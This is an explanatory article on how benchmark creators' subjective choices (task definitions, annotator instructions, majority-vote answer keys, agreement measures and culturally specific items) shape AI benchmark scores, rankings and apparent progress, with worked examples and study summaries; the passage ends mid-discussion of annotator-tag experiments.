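# Subjective choices in the design of AI benchmarks and their effect on measured progress

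## What is decided about a benchmark before any AI system takes it?

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed collection of questions or problems and a rule for turning a system's answers into a number. Companies quote benchmark results when they release a product, researchers use them to compare methods, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act use them to help assess risk. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove that supported a levelling rod and served as a reference point for measuring elevations.

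The designers of an AI benchmark make most of their decisions before any system takes the test. They decide which ability to test, which examples represent it, whose answer counts as correct and how to award points. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks, conclude that no benchmark is neutral, because all of them combine technical decisions with value judgements. That leaves open how much the decisions matter, since a different set might change every score in a published table of results and still leave the systems in the same order.

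### From an idea to a set of items

Suppose a shop wants software to check replies to customers before they go out. A small team collects 100 customer questions, each with a reply that an employee wrote, and asks people to label each reply "helpful" or "not helpful". An AI system then reads the same questions and replies and labels each reply, and the team counts how often its labels match the people's. The team members are the benchmark creators, who define the task, gather the material and set the scoring. Each question with its reply is an item.

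A benchmark's creators first decide what the test is for. In *ECBD*, a framework for benchmark design that borrows from educational testing, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) ask creators to start by specifying which systems will take the test, who will read the results, and what those readers will do with them. A shop that only wants to choose an AI product for itself can use its own customers' questions, but if it wants to publish a test for all retailers, it needs questions from many kinds of shop.

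The team next chooses the construct, the ability or quality that it wants to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical trait that nobody can observe directly. Here the construct is the ability to recognise a helpful reply, which depends on what "helpful" means. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain the difficulty by comparing height with socioeconomic status. A ruler measures height more or less directly. Researchers have to infer socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, from income, education or occupation, which they can combine in many ways. The measure they choose is an operationalisation of the construct. Even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to include shoes and whether sitting height is more relevant for someone who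 uses a wheelchair.

A written definition comes between the loose idea and the concrete test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adopts a scheme from Wallach and colleagues that separates the background concept (everything people might mean by "helpful"), the systematised concept (the meaning the creators commit to), the measurement instrument and the resulting measurements. The shop's team might define a reply as helpful if it answers the question correctly, while another team might define it as helpful if the customer can solve the problem after reading it. An accurate message saying that the shop does not repair the customer's model of kettle would meet the first definition but not the second.

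The team must also choose its 100 items. A random draw from one month's mail would contain mostly routine questions about delivery. A hand-picked set of angry complaints and technical problems would be a harder test, and perhaps a more useful one if routine questions cause the shop no trouble. Both samples are defensible, but a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Annotators and their instructions

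The people who label the replies are called annotators, a term that also covers people whom creators pay or recruit to write items or judge answers. The annotator pool is the group they come from. The shop could use its own staff, its customers, or crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks online. Staff know whether a reply is correct, while customers can better judge whether they would have understood it.

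A benchmark's labels depend as much on the instructions given to annotators as on who the annotators are. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes a descriptive approach, which invites annotators to apply their own views, from a prescriptive one, which asks them all to apply a single view set out in the guidelines. For example, "Would you find this reply helpful?" is descriptive, while "Mark a reply as helpful only if every statement in it is correct, whatever its tone" is prescriptive. The second instruction will probably bring more agreement, but it still rests on a judgement about tone, which the benchmark's creator made when writing the rule.

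In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) apply the science of measurement to benchmarks and conclude that changing the guidelines creates a new instrument. By that standard, the shop's 100 items under the two instructions are two different tests, even if both have the same name.

### One answer key from many labels

The team merges the annotators' labels into an answer key, the set of labels that the benchmark counts as correct, usually by majority vote. If three annotators label each reply, the label with at least two votes enters the key. A reply with two votes for "helpful" then appears in the key the same way as a reply with three. If the dissenting annotator had a good reason, the reply with two votes is a contested item, meaning that competent people defend different answers.

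The team could instead drop every item without a unanimous label, which would leave a cleaner but probably easier test. It could also let a senior member of staff decide the split cases, or keep the proportions and record that two thirds of the annotators found a reply helpful. Welty and colleagues object to the common habit of treating a majority or an average as the true value, since it only summarises what a particular group of people said. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, add that majority voting can hide real differences of perspective, and they point to disagreement even in language tasks that researchers once considered objective.

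Before merging the labels, careful creators check how far the annotators agree. The obvious measure, the percentage of items on which two annotators chose the same label, can mislead because two people who never read the replies would still agree on some of them. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching guide, gives the example of two raters who each say "yes" 80% of the time. By chance alone, both would say "yes" in 64% of cases and "no" in 4%, so they would agree on 68%.

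Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and Pₑ the proportion to expect by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The bottom of the fraction is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the top is how much the annotators' agreement did exceed it. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The table below applies the measure to two of the shop's annotators. The counts come from a worked example in Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), with the labels renamed.

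| | B: helpful | B: not helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| A: not helpful | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 50 + 20 = 70 replies, so Pₒ is 0.70. Annotator A says "helpful" 70% of the time and annotator B 60%. If each assigned labels at those rates without reading the replies, both would say "helpful" on 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of them and "not helpful" on 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. Pₑ is therefore 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35, which means the annotators' agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

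Calculating kappa also involves choices. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give three definitions of chance agreement, in which raters choose labels by flipping different coins: a fair coin, a separate biased coin for each rater (Cohen's version), or one biased coin for both. For the shop's table, these definitions give kappas of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.34. They note that with more than two annotators, the most common approach is to average over all pairs. The University of York guide reproduces a well-known scale on which 0.35 is "fair", but warns that what counts as a good value depends on what the labels are for.

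Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If two annotators each judge 95% of replies correctly and make their errors independently, they agree on 90.5% of replies regardless of how many are helpful. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the replies are helpful, but 0.45 if only one in twenty is. A low kappa can therefore result from an uneven mix of labels as well as from vague instructions, careless work or contested items, and kappa alone is not enough to identify the cause. A high kappa doesn't prove the labels are right either, because, as Artstein and Poesio observe, two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

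### From answers to one number

Once the key is in place, the team decides how to present the items to a system and how to score its answers. Some language models respond poorly to certain formats, so a low score may reflect the wording of the request more than the system's ability to judge replies. The simplest scoring rule gives one point for each match with the key, but the shop might prefer to penalise a system more heavily for approving a bad reply than for holding back a good one. Had the task been to write replies, the team would have needed a way to grade open-ended text, such as a rubric (a written list of criteria, often with points) or an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares other models' answers).

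Finally, the team averages the credit across all items. The score is (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀) / 100, where each s is the credit for one item. A plain average treats all items as equally important. If five of the 100 replies concern a dangerous electrical fault, a system that misjudges all five can still score 95%. The team then ranks the systems by their averages to produce a leaderboard.

Suppose a system scores 87% on a benchmark of 100 items. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) shows that readers need more assumptions as they draw broader conclusions from a score. The score itself records that the system matched the key on 87 of these items. Concluding that it would do about as well on new items of the same kind requires assuming that the system did not learn from the test items, that the items are a fair random sample, and that there are enough of them. With 100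 items, the usual 95% interval is wide, roughly 80% to 94%.

The claim that the system is good at recognising helpful replies goes further still. It depends on construct validity, which is how far a score supports claims about the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence about it, including whether the items cover all the important aspects of the construct, and whether the results correlate with results on tests of similar abilities but not with results on tests of different ones. An ambitious label such as "reasoning" needs more of this evidence than a modest one, which is why critics object when creators present a finite test as a measure of general ability.

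### Subjective choices, mistakes and two kinds of error

A choice is subjective here when competent people make it differently and the data do not show who is right. One example is whether to rate a blunt but correct reply as more helpful than a warm but vague one. Xu and colleagues note that annotators who compare answers may give different weight to accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone. More labels would show how common each preference is, but not which one the benchmark should reward. A subjective choice need not be arbitrary, since two benchmark creators can each have good reasons for choosing differently.

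A mistake is something its maker would correct if it were pointed out. For example, an annotator might click the wrong button or miss a line of the instructions, or a creator might copy a label into the wrong row. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure in *VariErr NLI*. Their annotators explained each label and, at least a month later, judged the explanations without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. The procedure can miss mistakes, since a stubborn annotator may stand by one, but it gives creators a way to remove errors from an answer key without deleting every minority view.

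How a flaw affects the results depends on whether the error it causes is systematic or random. The international vocabulary of measurement published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement of height as the true height plus an error. Errors from an unsteady hand on the ruler cancel out over many readings, but errors in heights taken from dating websites do not, because people overstate their height there, men more often and by more than women.

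Random errors in a benchmark's labels affect all systems similarly, at least on average. Suppose that slips reverse 5% of the labels in the shop's key at random. A system that would match a clean key on 90% of items would then score 86% on average (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05), and one that would match it on 80% would score 77%. The gap narrows from ten points to nine, but the better system stays ahead unless the test is small enough for chance to change the order.

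Systematic errors in an answer key favour some kinds of answer or system. Suppose hurried annotators judging 100 replies approve ten long ones that never address the question. One system, which scores 80% on a clean key, also tends to approve long replies and approves all ten. Another, which scores 85%, rejects them all. On the flawed key, the first system rises to 90% and the second falls to 75%.

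Like systematic error, a subjective choice still affects the result when the measurement is repeated. If the instructions count politeness as part of helpfulness, fifty more annotators will measure polite helpfulness more precisely. But a systematic error can be corrected against a reliable answer key, whereas no answer key is free of subjective choices. The only alternatives are keys based on different choices that other competent people would defend.

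### Score, ranking and trend

Readers use a benchmark for the score a system gets (such as 87%), the ranking of systems, and the trend in the best score over time, which people often read as the speed of progress in AI. A design choice that makes one of these unreliable may not affect the others.

If a stricter answer key lowers every system's score by seven points, the ranking and the trend stay the same. If it lowers only the scores of systems that approve long replies, the ranking can change. The trend also changes if older and newer systems differ in whether they approve long replies. Suppose last year's best system scores 70% under either key, while this year's best, which favours long replies, scores 85% under the lenient key and 78% under the strict one. The shop would then report a year's progress as 15 points under the lenient key or 8 under the strict one, even though the systems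 and the 100 items are the same.

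## How do creators' own ideas of the task get into the test?

The shop's team had to decide what "helpful" meant before it could label any replies. Creators of published benchmarks have the same problem with terms such as "reasoning" and "question answering". Their view of the task enters the test through the definition they adopt, the examples they show the people who write the items, and the material they choose to ask about.

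### Disagreement about what the task is

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes disagreement about what a task is (its conceptualisation) from disagreement about how to measure it (its operationalisation). One critic of the shop's test might reject the team's definition of a helpful reply, while another might accept it but doubt that crowdworkers can tell whether a reply about kettles is correct. Hiring kettle engineers would address the second objection but not the first.

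People who disagree about what a task is may have different abilities in mind. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. SNLI, a 2015 benchmark for this task, took its sentences from a single genre of text. MNLI followed in 2018, partly because its creators thought the task included handling many genres. Others disagree about which ways of reaching an answer are legitimate. Many researchers object when a system picks the right label from superficial cues in the wording.

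Some tasks also depend on what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which people agree are important but disagree about what they cover. Subramonian and colleagues give "language understanding" and "sentiment" as examples. They add that creators often set human performance as the goal without specifying which humans they mean, such as crowdworkers or trained linguists.

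Subramonian and colleagues read the papers that introduced the best-known benchmarks for eight language tasks and listed the abilities that each benchmark's creators claimed to test. The lists for a single task overlapped but often differed. For summarisation, the creators of XSum and CNN/Daily Mail both said that they were testing language understanding, but XSum's creators also wanted systems to produce new wording, while CNN/Daily Mail's wanted them to draw on knowledge from outside the article.

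The same researchers surveyed 46 people who work on language technology, most of them academics. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field understands each task. No task received a 6 from everyone. Ratings for natural language inference and for sentiment analysis, which identifies opinions and feelings in text, ranged from 2 to 6. Machine translation seemed better defined, but participants had a low opinion of the measures used to score it.

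This evidence is modest because the sample was small and the survey recorded participants' impressions of how well people agree, rather than collecting and comparing their definitions, which Subramonian and colleagues considered impractical. Few ratings fell below 4, so most participants thought the tasks were at least fairly well defined.

Benchmarks can also change what people take a task to be. SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark, pairs each question with a passage that contains the answer. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD shifted researchers' idea of question answering from an open-ended search for information towards reading comprehension. Later creators who adopted that idea would have been following a decision the SQuAD team made for its own test.

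### How often creators state a definition

*Measuring what Matters* is the largest review of these practices so far. It began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed those that were clearly off the subject, leaving 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

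Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested because the thing being measured, such as "harmlessness", has either many possible definitions or no clear one. That means about 41% of all the articles gave a widely agreed definition, 37% gave a contested one, and 22% gave none.

A contested definition can be acceptable, since a creator testing harmlessness, for example, has to choose some meaning for it. Readers who know the choice can decide whether it suits them. The articles without a definition are a bigger problem, because readers have to work out the creator's view from the test items. The reviewers recommend that creators of tests with contested definitions also say what they are leaving out, for example that repeating a memorised answer does not count as reasoning.

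In the review, 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. The review accepted weak evidence, including authors' mere suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third of the articles compared their benchmark with others on similar subjects.

These percentages also depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.524 on a version of kappa, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so other experts might have called more or fewer definitions contested. The review also covers only conference papers, so it omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

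### Example questions in the instructions

Even when creators define a task clearly, they often pay crowdworkers to write the questions and explain the task to them with a short description and a few examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, investigated whether crowdworkers imitate those examples. Earlier research had mostly traced repetitive questions to the crowdworkers' own writing habits.

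Parmar and colleagues obtained the instructions given to crowdworkers for 14 English-language benchmarks, most of which test question answering. The instructions contained about eight examples on average. For each benchmark, the researchers identified phrases of at least two words that recurred in the examples, merged similar ones, and called the most frequent the dominant pattern. On average, 72.7% of the examples followed this pattern, as did 60.5% of the benchmark items that the crowdworkers wrote.

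Quoref is meant to test whether a system can work out which expressions in a passage refer to the same person or thing. Four of the 11 examples in its instructions to crowdworkers began with "What is the name" or a close variant. So did 57% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote for the training set and 60% of those for the test set. A question about who "she" is, or which of two brothers left the house, would test the same ability.

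Parmar and colleagues think crowdworkers would have been unlikely to phrase their questions so similarly without the examples in their instructions. In MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, all three examples about duration used the phrase "How long", and so did 87.6% of the duration questions in the test. Writers could just as well have asked "For how much time" or "What is the duration of". The researchers also compared items that crowdworkers wrote with and without examples for MC-TACO and Quoref, and found the dominant pattern much less common without them. This comparison is the best evidence that the examples caused the repetition, although it covers only two of the 14 benchmarks.

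Providing more examples did not reliably solve the problem. In five benchmarks, crowdworkers amplified the dominant pattern even though the instructions contained a relatively large number of examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples instead, such as by showing each writer a different random selection from a growing pool of items.

To find out whether the repetition affects scores, the researchers split the items in seven benchmarks into those that followed the dominant pattern and those that did not. They trained language models either on the pattern items alone or on all the training items, then tested them on both kinds. They used the base and large versions of Google's T5, which have 220 million and 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), for every benchmark except DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, for which they used a single specialised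 model.

The published averages include DROP for the base models but not for the large ones. The table below leaves DROP out for both groups, so each row covers the same six benchmarks. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that overlap with the answer key.

| Training items | T5 size | Score on pattern items | Score on other items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern items only | Base | 52.6 | 44.0 | 8.6 |
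| Pattern items only | Large | 54.5 | 50.0 | 4.4 |
| All items | Base | 53.2 | 48.0 | 5.2 |
| All items | Large | 54.8 | 53.4 | 1.4 |

Models that had seen only the pattern did worse on questions that departed from it. With DROP included, scores fell by an average of 24.5% for the base models and 8.3% for the large models. DROP had the largest gap, with scores of 75.7 on pattern questions and 31.8 on the others.

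The gaps were smaller when models were trained on all the items, which is closer to how researchers used these benchmarks. The published average loss on items without the pattern was 7.1% for base models and 2.6% for large ones. On DROP the order reversed, with scores of 76.0 on items with the pattern and 78.9 on the others. The large T5 also did better on items without the pattern on three of its six benchmarks. On Quoref, though, it scored 92.1 on items with the pattern and 81.1 on the rest.

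The study therefore supports the claim that repetitive items can inflate a score, but the amount varied widely and was smaller for larger models. The wording may not have caused all of each gap, because the items outside the pattern may have been harder for other reasons. The study's models are tiny by current standards and were trained on items from the same benchmark that tested them, whereas companies usually test today's general-purpose models without such training. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much current systems gain from repetition, but Quoref's score still mostly reflects questions about names, however capable the system is.

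### Whose knowledge the items require

Many creators take some or all of their content from elsewhere. In the sample of *Measuring what Matters*, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from an earlier benchmark and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources. About 12% consisted entirely of readily available material, and another 27% relied on it in part. Such material reflects decisions that people made for another purpose. AIME, for example, is an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from its questions would poorly predict how well a system handles awkward numbers.

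MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics, law and history. Its creators compiled it from English-language sources, and other groups have since translated it into dozens of languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the questions depend on cultural knowledge. Its 200 paid and volunteer annotators labelled 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, and at least three people read each one. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators said that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

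By this rule, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Among those tagged with a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, followed by South Asian culture with 4%. The United States accounted for 73.9% of the Western questions. Among questions tagged with a single region, 64.5% required knowledge of North America and 20.4% of Europe. In one subject, Moral Scenarios, the system must judge actions by "moral standards in the US". A system that applied another country's standards would lose marks, even if it reasoned about them perfectly.

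Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models in many languages. For each language they ranked the models on all 2,850 questions, and checked how the order changed on only the culturally sensitive questions and on only the neutral ones. An average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, by a combined 3.7 places, compared with 5.7 models and a combined 7.3 places on the sensitive questions. Models that changed rank usually moved only one place, although in a few languages some moved four or five.

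This difference may have causes other than culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the overall one. There are only 792 sensitive questions, so chance can affect their ranking more. The subjects also differ. The humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions but 10% of the neutral ones, while science, technology and mathematics account for 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is better at philosophy than at physics would rank higher on the sensitive questions even if it knew little about American life.

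The subject mix may also explain why models scored higher on average on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' strength in the humanities and social sciences. In a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind, models scored lower on average on the sensitive questions. The researchers report that rankings still moved more on these questions, particularly in languages with little training text.

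### Tests with local content

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) later compared translated questions with questions written for speakers of each language. Hupkes and Bogoychev collected 500 questions in each of 31 languages. They started from the Wikipedia pages that readers of each language visited most, discarded topics that were well known worldwide, and asked native speakers to write questions about the rest. They also had the English questions translated into the other 30 languages and tested 11 models on both sets.

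For some languages, a model's score differed by up to 22 points between local and translated questions, but the ranking of the models did not change. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models, but are less suitable for deciding which languages need more work. A developer relying on translated questions could badly misjudge how well a model serves a particular country.

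*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings can change too. It tested 29 models in Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, comparing translated MMLU with tests that people had created in those languages, including school exams, a citizenship test and a broadcaster's quizzes. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.89 where the local test covered school and university subjects much like MMLU's, but 0.51 for SwedishFacts, a test about Swedish people and events. If there are no ties, translated MMLU and the local test put about 94% of model pairs in the same order in the first case and about 75% in the second.

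Large models tend to do well on any test, which can make two tests look more alike than they are. Thellmann and colleagues asked whether a model's score on translated MMLU helps predict its score on the local test after accounting for the model's size and general command of the language. It clearly helped in four of seven comparisons, made a marginal difference in two, and had no significant benefit for SwedishFacts. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven local tests with open-ended answers, so the difference in format may explain part of that result.

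Both studies found that scores depend heavily on whose knowledge a test requires. Their findings on rankings are harder to reconcile. MultiLoKo covers many more languages but only 11 models, and its local and translated questions have the same format and were built the same way. SwedishFacts differs from MMLU in nearly every respect. Thellmann and colleagues also found that rankings on the culturally sensitive and neutral parts of translated MMLU were highly stable, which suggests that sorting one test's questions by culture matters less than replacing the test. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a survey of this research, adds that locally grounded questions expose failures that are hard to detect with standard multilingual tests.

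Whether a question is culturally sensitive is a matter of judgement. *MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, used the language model GPT-4o to flag questions, with instructions to flag only those in which cultural differences clearly affected the correct answer. The model also flagged many others that mentioned religion, regional knowledge or niche cultural references, and it flagged far more questions than human experts did. Its creators removed every flagged question from the test, which made it less Western but also excluded some questions that the experts would have kept.

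### Finite tests and general ability

If every set of items favours somebody's knowledge and interests, so does a larger and more varied one. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that such a set cannot produce a test of general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

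Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a group of tests for language understanding. Researchers treated both as milestones towards general abilities, so Raji and colleagues argue that the creators should have chosen the contents systematically, guided by a theory of vision or language. GLUE's creators instead asked colleagues informally for suggestions and received 30. They narrowed these down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, file formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. GLUE ended up with no test of pragmatics, or how context affects meaning.

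ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, an English-language word database that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The categories include individual dog breeds and "New Zealand beach". One analysis found that 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Another found that image searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

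Raji and colleagues also hold that no choice of dataset would be good enough, because any dataset is finite and reflects somebody's perspective, while knowledge of the world is open-ended. They argue that making the dataset larger does not solve this problem.

A benchmark's creator can't draw a random sample of everything that a person can do with language, because nobody has a list of it. This makes it harder to draw general conclusions from a benchmark than from a poll, where 1,000 voters can be informative about millions because the pollster knows roughly who the voters are and can draw from them at random.

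A better objection is that a narrow test may predict performance on material far outside its own content. Thellmann and colleagues cite several studies that found a strong general factor in language models, meaning that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. This is a reason to take a high MMLU score as a sign of broader ability, but it is an empirical one and has to be checked for each new use. In the Swedish case, the pattern held much better for exam subjects than for local facts.

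Defenders of narrow tests can also argue that evaluation was slower and methods were harder to compare before such tests existed. In the 1980s, researchers on speech recognition and machine translation began to work with shared data, a common task and an independent scorer, an arrangement called the Common Task Framework. According to Raji and colleagues, researchers who had previously obtained new results about twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. In face recognition, few groups had tested their methods on the same images before a shared American database appeared in the 1990s, so nobody could make an informed comparison of the methods. Other experts could have chosen different images or a different way of scoring, but researchers needed someone to choose a common set and scoring method before they could compare their results.

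Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, and they recommend that creators build them for concrete, well-scoped tasks. They object to the claims that people attach to the results, such as Microsoft's 2021 announcement that beating the human score on SuperGLUE was "an important milestone toward general AI".

GSM8K's creators make a narrower claim for it, describing it as a set of grade-school maths problems that require basic arithmetic and are useful for probing informal reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* judges it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but calls for more care in extending the result to logical reasoning. Because its creators said what kind of problems they had chosen, readers who define mathematical reasoning differently can still use GSM8K to compare how two systems handle school problems.

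## Whose judgment becomes the correct answer?

The answer keys of many benchmarks record what a few people thought. Their answers can't be checked the way anyone can check a grade-school maths problem with arithmetic. In natural language inference, for example, annotators give each pair of sentences one of three labels: entailment if the second follows from the first, contradiction if it conflicts with the first, and neutral if it does neither.

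One SNLI item describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached. Its second sentence is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so entailment went into the answer key. That label is defensible, because someone under an open parachute is normally on the way down and can expect to land safely. But "falling to safety" suggests an escape from danger, and the person may be gliding for fun, which supports neutral. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) asked 100 more people to label the item for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, and 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

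A system that answers "neutral" still gets no credit, just as if it had misread a clear sentence. Once the vote is reduced to a single label, a reader of the score can't tell these two failures apart.

### Asking a hundred people instead of five

Nie and colleagues built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from three benchmarks. From SNLI and MNLI, they chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The table shows four of these items, with the sentences shortened.

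| First sentence | Second sentence | Original 5 labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| Men go for a drink and see a blonde with a fabulous figure | The men didn't appreciate her figure | 3 contradiction, 2 neutral | 56 contradiction, 44 neutral |
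| He saw Adrin cocking a pair of pistols | He saw Adrin preparing to fire | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

The extra annotators largely agreed on the items about the headphones and the pistols, both times choosing a different label from the answer key, but remained divided on the other two. A three-to-two vote can therefore come from a population that is evenly divided or from one that largely agrees. If 60% of people would choose one label and 40% another, a random group of five will give a majority to the less popular label about 32% of the time. With a 90–10 split this happens less than 1% of the time, so chance alone may not explain the original label on the headphones item. Nie and colleagues told their annotators to choose entailment only if a statement was "definitely correct", which may have encouraged a stricter reading.

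Among the items with a three-to-two vote, the most common new label differed from the answer key for 25% of those from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI. Nie and colleagues selected these items from full sets of roughly 10,000 each, so the items whose label differed make up about 4% of the SNLI set and 5% of the MNLI set.

Careless work is unlikely to explain the even splits. About 40% of would-be annotators failed an entry test of five easy items, and Nie and colleagues blocked 14% for poor results on later checks. They also had a separate group of 100 people label 200 items from each benchmark. The two groups divided in very similar proportions, so a hundred votes gave a reliable picture of how people were split. But the votes did not always reliably identify the most common label, which differed between the groups on 6% of the SNLI items and 14% of the MNLI items.

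The language models of the time matched the most common label on about 90% of the items where annotators agreed most and about 50% of those where they agreed least. Nie and colleagues doubt that comparing systems on the remaining errors was useful, since doing better would largely have meant guessing which label more annotators had chosen.

ChaosNLI is a poor guide to how common contested items are, because its creators mostly looked for disagreement. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), an earlier study, is a better guide. The researchers took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference benchmarks and asked 50 crowdworkers per pair to rate, on a sliding scale, how likely the second sentence was to be true. After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

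If everyone had the same answer in mind and differed only through random error, the ratings for a pair would form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster of answers, but in 20% of pairs a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the total weight. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something is always forceful.

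Missing context does not seem to explain the disagreement, because people disagreed more when they saw more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Some of the increase could be due to fatigue, since longer texts are more tiring to read. But fatigue should scatter the ratings, whereas the ratings for sentences and paragraphs showed more evidence of separate clusters than those for words.

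### Mistakes among the disagreements

Some of the disagreement in ChaosNLI was nevertheless error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues applied their procedure to 500 of its MNLI items, having four annotators return to their own explanations. The procedure identified at least one label as an error in 188 items. Removing those labels reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, which means many items still had more than one label that an annotator stood by.

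In one of these items, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the highest price can't be inferred from a low one. One chose entailment and another contradiction, and both later rejected their own explanations. Two other annotators, half the group, accepted the explanation for contradiction, but the procedure removed that label because the annotator who chose it had rejected the explanation.

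Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out the possible causes of a wrong label in an equation:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Y is the label an annotator gives, and μ is the true label. β represents the difficulty of the item, as in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could grammatically describe either the bird or the cage. ρ represents the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as a lack of medical knowledge, and σ represents passing conditions, such as tiredness.

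In the equation, adding annotators averages out tiredness, and also personal tendencies if the pool is varied enough for them to cancel. The effect of the item's difficulty remains because it influences everyone who reads the item. Chew and colleagues also give a version of the equation in which each annotator has their own true label, so there may be no single answer for a vote to recover. They found evidence of all these influences in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data.

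### When the same person writes the question and the answer

In many benchmarks, the correct answer comes from the crowdworker who wrote the question rather than from a vote, and a small number of productive workers may write most of the questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) investigates whether a system can then score well by learning those workers' habits.

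"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" (2019) reports experiments with BERT, a Google language model from 2018, trained on items from three benchmarks: MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another; OpenBookQA, which asks science questions; and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. In one experiment, each item had a tag identifying its writer. The tag contains nothing about science or common sense, so it should help the model only if the link between a text and its answer depends partly on who wrote the text. For example, one writer might habitually use negative words in sentences meant to contradict another.

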